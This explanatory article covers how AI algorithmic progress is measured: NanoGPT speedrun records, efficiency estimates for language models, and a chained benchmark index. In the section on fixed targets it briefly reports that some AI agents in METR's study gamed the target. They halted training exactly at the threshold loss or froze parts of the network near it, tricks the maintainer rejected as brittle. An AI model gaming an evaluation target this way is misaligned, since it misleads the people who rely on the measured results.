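| 2 | Tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
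| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) | 24.9 | 1.26 | 1.81 |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 | 2.02 |
| 5 | Several changes to the network | 15.2 | 1.47 | 2.96 |

Multiplying the four gains gives (45/31.4) × (31.4/24.9) × (24.9/22.3) × (22.3/15.2). The intermediate times cancel, leaving 45/15.2, the direct comparison of the first and last times. Chaining is exact as long as the target and the hardware stay the same, because an index of one product has no weights that could change from link to link.

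Nominally identical machines with eight H100s can differ slightly in speed, so contestants rerun the current record on their own machine and measure their improvement there. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but a contestant could only reproduce it in 86.74 seconds and then cut that to 86.22. The organizers subtracted the difference of 0.52 seconds from the official time and listed 85.58. This is the movement splice of a price index, and small errors can add up over 81 links, especially since lucky measurements are more likely to become records. But anyone can check the total speedup by running an old program and a new one on the same machine, which statistical agencies can't do with discontinued goods.

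The organizers also changed the rules after record 21. They started timing ten steps that had not previously counted, and banned a setting that saved three seconds of training but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation. When they re-timed the same program under the new rules, its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, so the old and new series can be linked exactly at that point.

Exact chaining does not determine how much each idea contributed. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold gain, by where the main idea came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6. These factors multiply to the total, apart from rounding, but a different order of discovery could have produced a different split, because the gain from a technique depends on what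 is already in the program. In a related speedrun described in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the model Kimi K3 deleted two changes that had helped set its previous record, after a later change had made them useless.

Because a large share of the ideas were imported, the 33-fold gain is also a poor guide to the speed of research. By record 19, in January 2025, training was already 14 times faster, mostly because contestants had added known techniques to Karpathy's program. The remaining 2.3-fold gain took 15 months. The index grew about sixfold a year measured from May 2024, but only about twofold a year measured from January 2025, which is closer to the rate at which contestants found new improvements.

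### Time, operations and dollars

Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so their index excludes gains from less precise arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. The speedrun measures time, so it includes both. The only change in record 7 was a new version of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. The AI system in *Aster* (2026) set a later record, cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by moving data in the chips' memory more efficiently and avoiding repeated calculations.

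Such gains are a small part of the total. Gundlach (2026), in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record and found that everything other than fewer operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Jordan's figures from early 2025 fit this estimate. By then, training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Gundlach points out that Karpathy's program already used its chips efficiently, so there was less to gain than there would have been in 2019. Fixed overheads such as loading data take up a growing share of a run that lasts little more than a minute, so time will become a worse measure of algorithmic progress if the record keeps falling.

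A cost in dollars also depends on the price of computing operations. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that matching GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall. Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation fell roughly tenfold from 2019 to 2024. The remaining factor of about 60 would come from algorithms, software, data and any fall in chip prices after 2024.

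### The cost of one more percent

In July 2026, METR estimated how much work went into the speedrun's gains, which an efficiency index doesn't show. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records with a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percent. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up because they were too low for the six known cases. The result was about 16 hours per percent since record 19, which at $150 an hour costs roughly $2,500 per percent.

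The true cost is probably higher, because METR left out about 500 additional hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six sampled records. The estimate also excludes the research behind borrowed ideas. Before record 19, when most ideas were borrowed, each percent of improvement cost only about $200.

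METR found no clear rise in the work needed to cut the record time by another percent as it fell from three minutes to one and a half. If that is right, the index depends mainly on how much work people put in. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by another 20% in three months. A plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people have run out of ideas.

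METR then compared AI agents with people by means of an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so the horizon marks where it becomes cheaper to hire people. Six models started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it vanished when METR reran their programs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

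| Human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because the human figure covers only labor, while experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. But the human contestants said they spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records, so most of the difference comes from how wastefully the agents experimented.

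Other automated systems have gone further. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reported in June 2026 that a system from the company Recursive had cut the record by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, equivalent to about $7,000 of human work at METR's rate. In August, Prime Intellect published 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Claude Fable 5 got from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in just under nine days, against a human record of 2,600. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's results are hard to compare with METR's because its agents started well behind the human record and could gain a lot by rediscovering known ideas, whereas METR's started close to it.

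### What a fixed target misses

Contestants tune their programs to the target. Some of METR's agents stopped training as soon as the loss reached 3.28, or froze part of the network when it came within 0.001 of that value. The speedrun's maintainer would have rejected these tricks as brittle, and judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's was fit to include. Human contestants also tune to the target, in milder ways. Jordan concedes that some of the methods in the record are unlikely to work in larger models, although developers have used Muon to train large ones such as Kimi K2.

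The rules also exclude some real progress. In January 2025, one contestant reached 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer, when the official record was just under three minutes. The run didn't count because it changed the tokens. Better training data can't count either.

A target also loses relevance as the frontier advances. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the early 2025 program needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, a billionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. An index with an old target can also miss important advances. The image network VGG-11 reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute at every accuracy level both could reach, so it never appears among the records in the AlexNet index.

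New capabilities are the hardest to index, because there is no compute figure for them in the base year. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so the index starts at 1 in 2012 and leaves out the advance AlexNet made. Hernandez and Brown believe that first-time achievements account for more of algorithmic progress than the later savings in compute. They guess that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody has run that experiment, and for most new capabilities it would be far too expensive. The base-year figure therefore has to be estimated from a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts how an old method would perform with more compute than anyone has given it.

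## Algorithmic efficiency of language models

Researchers estimate gains in the efficiency of language models by fitting curves to published data on each model's performance, compute use and release date. Retraining a decade of large models to measure how much compute each method needs for the same result would be too expensive. Estimates of the efficiency gain range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because of noise, but also because they hold different things constant and because the gain itself probably depends on how much compute the developer has.

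### Effective compute and the 2024 estimate

Effective compute, as Hernandez and Brown calculated it, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If a new model uses 1,000 times as much compute as an old one, and its methods need a tenth as much compute to reach any given result, its effective compute is 10,000 times the old model's, because the old methods would have needed that much to match it. This calculation is valid only if the new methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the new methods must shift the whole line left without making it steeper.

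Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, built this assumption into the best-known early estimate. They started from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and his coauthors then replaced N and D with effective values that grow at steady rates:

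N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year, so a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if physical compute stays constant. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

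They fitted about 90 versions of this equation to data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on two collections of Wikipedia text and the older Penn Treebank. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to threefold.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of this extrapolation. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they warned that new methods might save little or nothing in small models. They also tried equations in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that the saving depends on scale. These fit the data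 nearly as well as their preferred version, so they could not determine from the data whether the saving is the same at every scale, as the calculation of effective compute assumes.

The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, explains how this can distort the result. The rate of progress is the improvement that the fit attributes to time divided by the improvement that it attributes to more data. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes too much improvement to data and understates progress. But the fitted exponent for data is only about 0.04, far below what experiments with a single method find, which suggests that the fit attributes too little improvement to data and overstates progress. Whitfill's first-pass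 correction divides the rate by about nine. Applied to the whole estimate, this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the objection may be devastating.

### Sixfold a year from capability scores

In 2025, Epoch AI made a new estimate that holds constant a capability score, a single number that combines many benchmarks, instead of loss on old text collections. It relates a model's score to its training compute F:

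score = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much the score rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the model's methods and data. To separate the two, Epoch first estimated k within families of models that share methods and data and differ mainly in size. It then used this k to calculate b for every other model and tracked how b rose among the best models. It left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because their own training compute understates the compute it took to make them.

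On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. A rise in b can replace compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. Only three families had enough data to estimate k, with four models in each, and they disagree:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |

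A lower k means compute does less to raise scores, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Epoch distrusts the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, and its full range of estimates runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. The central estimate also depends on the choice of frontier, and it rose from sixfold to ninefold when Epoch followed the models with the highest b instead of those with the highest scores.

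The sixfold figure does not necessarily show that progress sped up after 2023. Training on mathematics, code and exam questions raises benchmark scores but does little to improve predictions of Wikipedia text, so the two estimates could differ even for the same models. The new estimate also keeps the old assumption that methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, because Epoch did not have enough data to test it.

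### Catching up with a level already reached

Matching an existing model is easier than building the first model at that level, because the developer knows that the level is attainable, can copy published methods and can often train on the better model's outputs. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that these later developers need. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve from better methods alone if compute stayed fixed. It is harder to measure because it requires an estimate of how old methods would perform with today's compute, whereas anyone with data on compute and scores can measure catch-up progress directly.

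An analysis from December 2025 did so for models released since 2023, in five steps:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks.
2. List every model that reached this score, with its release date and estimated training compute.
3. Keep the record holders, meaning the models that used less compute than any earlier one on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall.
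5. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

The median slope was a 16-fold fall a year, and an average with subjective weights was 57-fold. Individual slopes ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold slope came from a score of 45, where six models set records within seven months. Leaving out this score lowers the weighted average to 25-fold.

Critics of the analysis argued that it often measures progress from models made by inefficient developers. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 may have reached their scores simply by using a lot of compute, which makes the next model at the same level look like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's score band about a week after Grok 3 came out, with much less compute, and no algorithm improved that much in a week. Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 left the median at 16-fold but lowered the average to 44-fold, so the critics were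 wrong that these two models drove the whole result. A related problem is that the analysis omits OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside OpenAI has a good estimate of its compute. o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute.

Later models are also more likely to have been trained on benchmark questions, or on material written to resemble them. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests this.

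Distillation raises measured catch-up further. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of that model's training compute, not counting the larger model's own training. Such gains should be included when estimating how soon a small group could afford to reproduce today's best model, because that model will be available to learn from. They are less relevant to how fast the frontier would move with fixed compute, since the leading developer has no better model to copy.

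Newer models use more compute to answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with about an eleventh of the compute used for Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher. But it generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the same tests, and the extra tokens offset part of the saving in training compute.

| Estimate | Models | What it holds constant | Yearly fall in compute |
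|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on three text collections | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models to 2025, not distilled | Capability score | 6× (1–50) |
| Catch-up analysis | 2023–2025 | Minimum score on one benchmark index | 16× or 57× |

The disagreement over catch-up was smaller than it looked. For the year to September 2026, the analyst forecast a 20-fold fall and the main critic forecast about 13-fold. Ho's best guess in early 2026, for all kinds of training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He found the implications hard to believe. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came nearly six years after GPT-2, would have to be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different.

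### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, changing one component of a model at a time and retraining it. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest reductions in compute came from a better way of normalizing signals inside the network (a factor of 1.87) and the optimizer AdamW (1.67). A newer way of encoding word positions reduced compute by a factor of 1.44, a new activation function by 1.17, and learning-rate schedules by almost nothing.

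These factors also overstate what the components achieve together. Multiplying them by the gain from switching to transformers gives a predicted 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. The gap may arise because an old component works worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for. Even including published estimates of the gains from better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, the total came to about 76-fold.

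Gundlach and his coauthors next varied the scale, training LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million. They fitted a power law to the part of the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9. This part fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern transformers, where C is compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a total loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. When they put four older components back into the transformer, the scaling barely changed, to C^−0.089, so nearly all the difference in slope came from the basic design.

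An example with rounder exponents shows why such a small difference matters. Suppose that error falls as C^−0.10 under an old method and as C^−0.12 under a new one, with compute C measured in units that make the two errors equal at C = 1. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2, because (C^1.2)^−0.10 = C^−0.12. The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.2.

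| Compute under the new method | Compute the old method needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 16× |
| 10⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁹ | 40× |
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 100× |

If a developer adopts the new method at a compute of 10⁶ and later trains at 10¹⁰, its measured saving rises from 16 to 100 without any further algorithmic improvement. If its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the long-run trend for notable models, the saving grows by a third every year. An estimate that relates efficiency only to the date will count this growth as steady algorithmic progress.

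Effective compute then no longer has a single value. If a developer moves from the old method at 10⁶ to the new one at 10¹⁰, its physical compute rises 10,000-fold. The old method would need 10¹² to match the new result, so measured in old-method compute, effective compute rises from 10⁶ to 10¹² and better methods contribute a factor of 100. The new method would need only 10⁵ to match the starting point, so measured in new-method compute, effective compute rises from 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ and better methods contribute a factor of 10. Both answers are correct, just as the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes are both correct measures of the same price change.

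Gundlach and colleagues show how strongly measured efficiency growth can depend on the reference algorithm. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about 2 relative to ordinary transformers. Measured efficiency can therefore grow quickly without any improvement over the methods developers already use.

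To see how much of the 22,000-fold gain this could explain, they extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The second row is a correction from 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data. This correction also matters more at larger scales. Together, the first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and applies only to large models. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain would have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over a decade.

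The experiments are good evidence that transformers improve relative to LSTMs as models grow, over the range tested, but the evidence for the figure of 3,360 is much weaker. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, and the total was 6,930 in an earlier version of the paper. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

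Treating a match with 22,000 as confirmation is also risky, because that number may itself be wrong. Whitfill's correction would reduce it to its ninth root, about 3. That looks too low, because the experiments found a 7.9-fold gain even in tiny models, but a smaller correction could still leave a much smaller gain to attribute to scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates how much less efficiency improves for a developer whose compute does not grow. Using figures from the earlier version of the paper, it puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold along the rising trend in compute, a doubling about every 7 months, and at 155-fold for a constant 10¹⁸ operations, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers. Forethought also thinks the experiments may understate the role of scale.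 Gundlach's group counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies found savings that grow with compute, one estimating sevenfold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰.

Economic models of AI research usually treat capability as algorithms multiplied by compute, and attribute whatever compute does not explain to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects that formula and sketches an opposite extreme, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If reality is close to that extreme, past efficiency gains are weak evidence of what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

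### Different kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that a single rate hides several kinds of progress that behave differently:

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The transformer, then probably less than 10× from 2018 to 2026 |
| Methods for handling long texts | Very important, but no figure |
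| Tuning for particular hardware and training setups | Perhaps 3× to 20× for a given setup, up to a ceiling |
| Better training data | Important, but no figure |
| New abilities, such as reasoning and handling images | Not a gain in efficiency |

A tenfold gain over eight years is about 33% a year, far below any of the estimates above. Byrnes regards the halving time of about eight months as mostly an artifact of scale, because statisticians keep crediting developers with a switch they made once. His case rests entirely on Gundlach's experiments, so it adds no independent evidence. "Artifact" is also too strong, since a developer that had kept using LSTMs would need far more compute to match today's models. The gain is real relative to that alternative, but it is a bad measure of how fast researchers find new ideas.

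Byrnes also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic efficiency improves about fourfold a year, because he suspects it involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and, because they are hard to connect, the share of their peak speed it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who compares one year with the next sees more chips running at an unchanged 60%. Multiplying the engineers' 1.5 by the full growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes has no inside knowledge of what Amodei included, and says he has never trained a language model.

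As a check, he splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 into plausible factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware-specific tuning and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

Seven months later, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, reported measurements for two of the four parts. They trained models on combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. These results are close to Byrnes's guesses of 8 and 5, and they support Millidge's view that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

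The two gains again do not multiply. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold saving in compute, but moving from the methods and data of 2019 to those of 2025 saved about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but this does not necessarily mean that the compute savings multiply.

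Better data may help less at larger scale, even though the transformer helps more. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. If so, the 12-fold gain would be smaller at the frontier. But they did not test synthetic data or material written by experts, on which the leading companies spend heavily. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than old ideas becoming more effective at larger scale.

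Some of the most valuable work on training methods doesn't appear in any of these multipliers. As models grew, training runs became unstable or exceeded available memory, and researchers spent much of their effort fixing these problems. Such fixes may save no compute in a small model. Their main effect is to make larger runs possible, and the resulting gain then appears in a calculation of effective compute as a gain from hardware.

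## The Aggregate State of the Art Index: chaining thousands of benchmarks

Capability is harder to measure across the whole field of AI than compute or efficiency, because there are thousands of benchmarks and many are in use for only a few years. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) combined them into a single series, the Aggregate State of the Art in ML (machine learning) Index. They modeled it on stock-market indices such as the S&P 500, which continue even as their members change.

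The index's data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from research papers. In November 2024 the site had 8,858 usable benchmarks, each a combination of a task and a dataset, such as English-to-German translation on one set of sentences. Only 1,106 of them had ten or more results. The records begin in 1998, but the first improvement dates from 2004, and there were only 50 benchmarks by 2009, the base year of the index.

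### How the index works

Each day, Douglas and Verstyuk look for benchmarks with a new record. If higher scores are better, as with accuracy, the gain is the new record divided by the old one, minus 1. If lower scores are better, as with error rates, the gain is 1 minus the new record divided by the old one. They average the day's gains, add 1 and multiply the index by the result, so the index is chained daily.

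The index has six versions, which combine two kinds of weights with three ways of allowing for the number of benchmarks. The weights are either equal or proportional to activity, the number of results researchers have reported on a benchmark so far. The simple versions use the average gain without adjustment. The expanding versions multiply it by the ratio of improved benchmarks to all benchmarks to date. The renewing versions multiply it by the ratio of improved benchmarks to those added in the last 365 days.

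Suppose there are 100 benchmarks, 20 of them less than a year old, and two benchmarks have new records on the same day. One has 30 results and gains 10%, and the other has 10 results and gains 30%.

| Rise in the index that day | Equal weights | Activity weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20% | 15% |
| Expanding (× 2/100) | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Renewing (× 2/20) | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The simple version leaves out the 98 benchmarks that did not improve. It also depends on timing, since two gains of 10% raise it by 10% if they fall on the same day and by 21% if they fall on different days. The other versions largely avoid this problem because each gain adds its own small amount.

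Douglas and Verstyuk prefer the renewing version with activity weights. In the expanding version, benchmarks that researchers have abandoned stay in the denominator and hold down growth. The renewing version avoids this by dropping every benchmark from the denominator after a year, but that includes benchmarks still in use, whose new records continue to count. In the example, it grows five times as fast as the expanding version only because a fifth of the benchmarks are new. The index's growth rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of version, which is unrelated to how much the models improved.

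### Computing power, researchers and output

Douglas and Verstyuk found that benchmark measures, including their index and the ratings of chess programs, double about every 2.5 to 3 years, or grow 26% to 32% a year. The numbers of AI papers and patents double only about every ten years over the full period, although patents have grown as fast as the index since 2012. Computing resources double about every two years. The benchmark doubling time can only apply to measures without a ceiling, since a network that classifies 79% of pictures correctly, as AlexNet did, can't double its accuracy.

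To explain why output grows so much more slowly than computing, they used a production function, an economist's formula that relates output to inputs:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity, which is assumed to be constant apart from random variation. Doubling K raises output by 15%, and doubling L raises it by 74%. If K doubles every two years and L stays the same, output doubles every ten years, which matches the growth in papers and patents. If L also doubled every 20 years, output would double about every seven years.

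Capital's exponent of 0.2 comes from official accounts of the US research and development industry for 2017. In a competitive market, each input's exponent equals its share of the industry's income. Employees received about 80% of the income, so Douglas and Verstyuk assigned the remaining 20% to capital. For the whole US economy, capital's share was about 45%. They measured K by US investment in computers, converted to operations per second and reduced for depreciation. They measured L by the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in census data. They fitted only the average level of A to each output measure, not the growth rate.

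| Output measure | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Aggregate index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modeling (Penn Treebank) | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 12 | 0.66 |

The model's R², the share of variation it explains, is 0.73 for the index. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a series rises steadily, a model that grows at half the right rate still gets an R² of 0.75 if it matches the series' average level.

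The index has grown faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing, which they hold constant in the model, has risen. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. They also cite an estimate that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months over the same period. If K had grown that fast, an exponent of 0.2 would imply that output doubled every 2.5 years, close to the growth of the index. But the number of papers would then also have doubled every 2.5 years, which it did not.

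A more basic problem is that the model treats a level of performance like a yearly flow of papers. With a fixed number of researchers and computers, it predicts a constant number of papers a year, which is reasonable, but it also predicts a constant benchmark index, which would mean that the researchers never set another record. In growth models, research inputs usually determine the rate of improvement instead, as in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

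The exponent is also doubtful for AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US National Science Foundation data in which labor is about 70% of research spending, which would imply an exponent of about 0.3. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the roles of computing and researchers from published models for two computer vision tasks. Their results imply that computing should receive 29% to 44% of research spending. With exponents in that range, output would double every 4.5 to 7 years if K doubled every two years.

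Even a better exponent might not stay constant. The formula assumes that researchers and computing can replace each other to a moderate degree, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Besiroglu and his coauthors found values close to 1 for computer vision. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity in two ways using data on four AI companies. When they counted raw computing power, they got 2.58, which means that computing easily replaces researchers. They got about zero, which means that computing can't replace researchers at all, when they counted the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest models. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training.

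### Accuracy or error

When accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. The index records a gain of 10% if the benchmark reports accuracy and 90% if it reports error, although the models and their answers are the same.

The error formula also depends on how many records it takes to get there. The table shows the result of multiplying the gains on this one benchmark, with the error falling by the same proportion at each step:

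| Number of records between 10% and 1% error | Accuracy formula | Error formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 6.49 |

With ever smaller steps, the error formula approaches 10, the actual factor by which errors fell. A field that publishes many small improvements therefore gets a higher index than one that makes the same progress in a single jump. For the same reason, a missing record between two others lowers the result of the error formula, but it doesn't change the result of the accuracy formula. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) estimated from a small sample that Papers With Code contained only about a third of published record results.

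Scores without a ceiling can have even larger effects. A rise from 1,000 to 10,000 points in a video game counts as a 900% gain, 90 times the gain for the rise in accuracy from 90% to 99%. Douglas and Verstyuk label ten increases on their chart of the index, and three of them have an Atari game as the example.

Besiroglu and colleagues avoid choosing between accuracy and error by measuring the odds of a correct answer, P/(1 − P), where P is accuracy. A rise from 90% to 99% takes the odds from 9 to 99, an 11-fold gain, which is the 1.1-fold gain in accuracy multiplied by the tenfold fall in error. The total gain is the same however many steps the rise is split into. Chess ratings work similarly, with a 400-point lead corresponding to tenfold odds. But the odds scale treats a rise from 50% to 90% as equal to one from 90% to 98.8%, and nobody has shown that the two gains are equally difficult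 or useful in general.

Odds also don't correct for a benchmark's true floor and ceiling. As Ott and colleagues point out, random guessing scores 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers, while wrong labels can make 100% unattainable. They divided each improvement by the total improvement from the first record to the latest. Accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% give steps of 56% and 44%, as do the corresponding error rates. But the steps always total 100%, so this scale can show when results on a benchmark improved but not whether they improved more than on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids chaining percentage gains by using a statistical model to put all its benchmarks on one scale.

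The choice of scale also affects the production function. A change of units that multiplies every value by the same factor, such as from meters to feet, changes only the constant A. But switching from accuracy to error or odds changes the growth rate, and therefore the exponent that best fits the data.

### New benchmarks as growth

The comparison with stock-market indices does not hold when a new benchmark is added. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology* says the company divides the total market value of the stocks by a divisor, which it adjusts so that adding or deleting a stock does not move the index. Douglas and Verstyuk want new benchmarks to count, and describe their index as measuring both better results and the growing number of benchmarks.

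Their formulas do not fully specify how a new benchmark enters the index, because its first result has no earlier record to compare with. In the example above, suppose a new benchmark also appears that day. If its first result counts as an improvement with the average gain, the preferred index rises by 15% × 3/21, or 2.1%, instead of 1.5%. If it does not count, the new benchmark only enlarges the denominator, and the index rises by 15% × 2/21, or 1.4%. In the second case, the index would rise faster in a year with few new benchmarks. Ott and colleagues found that researchers created fewer new language benchmarks in 2020 than in the preceding years.

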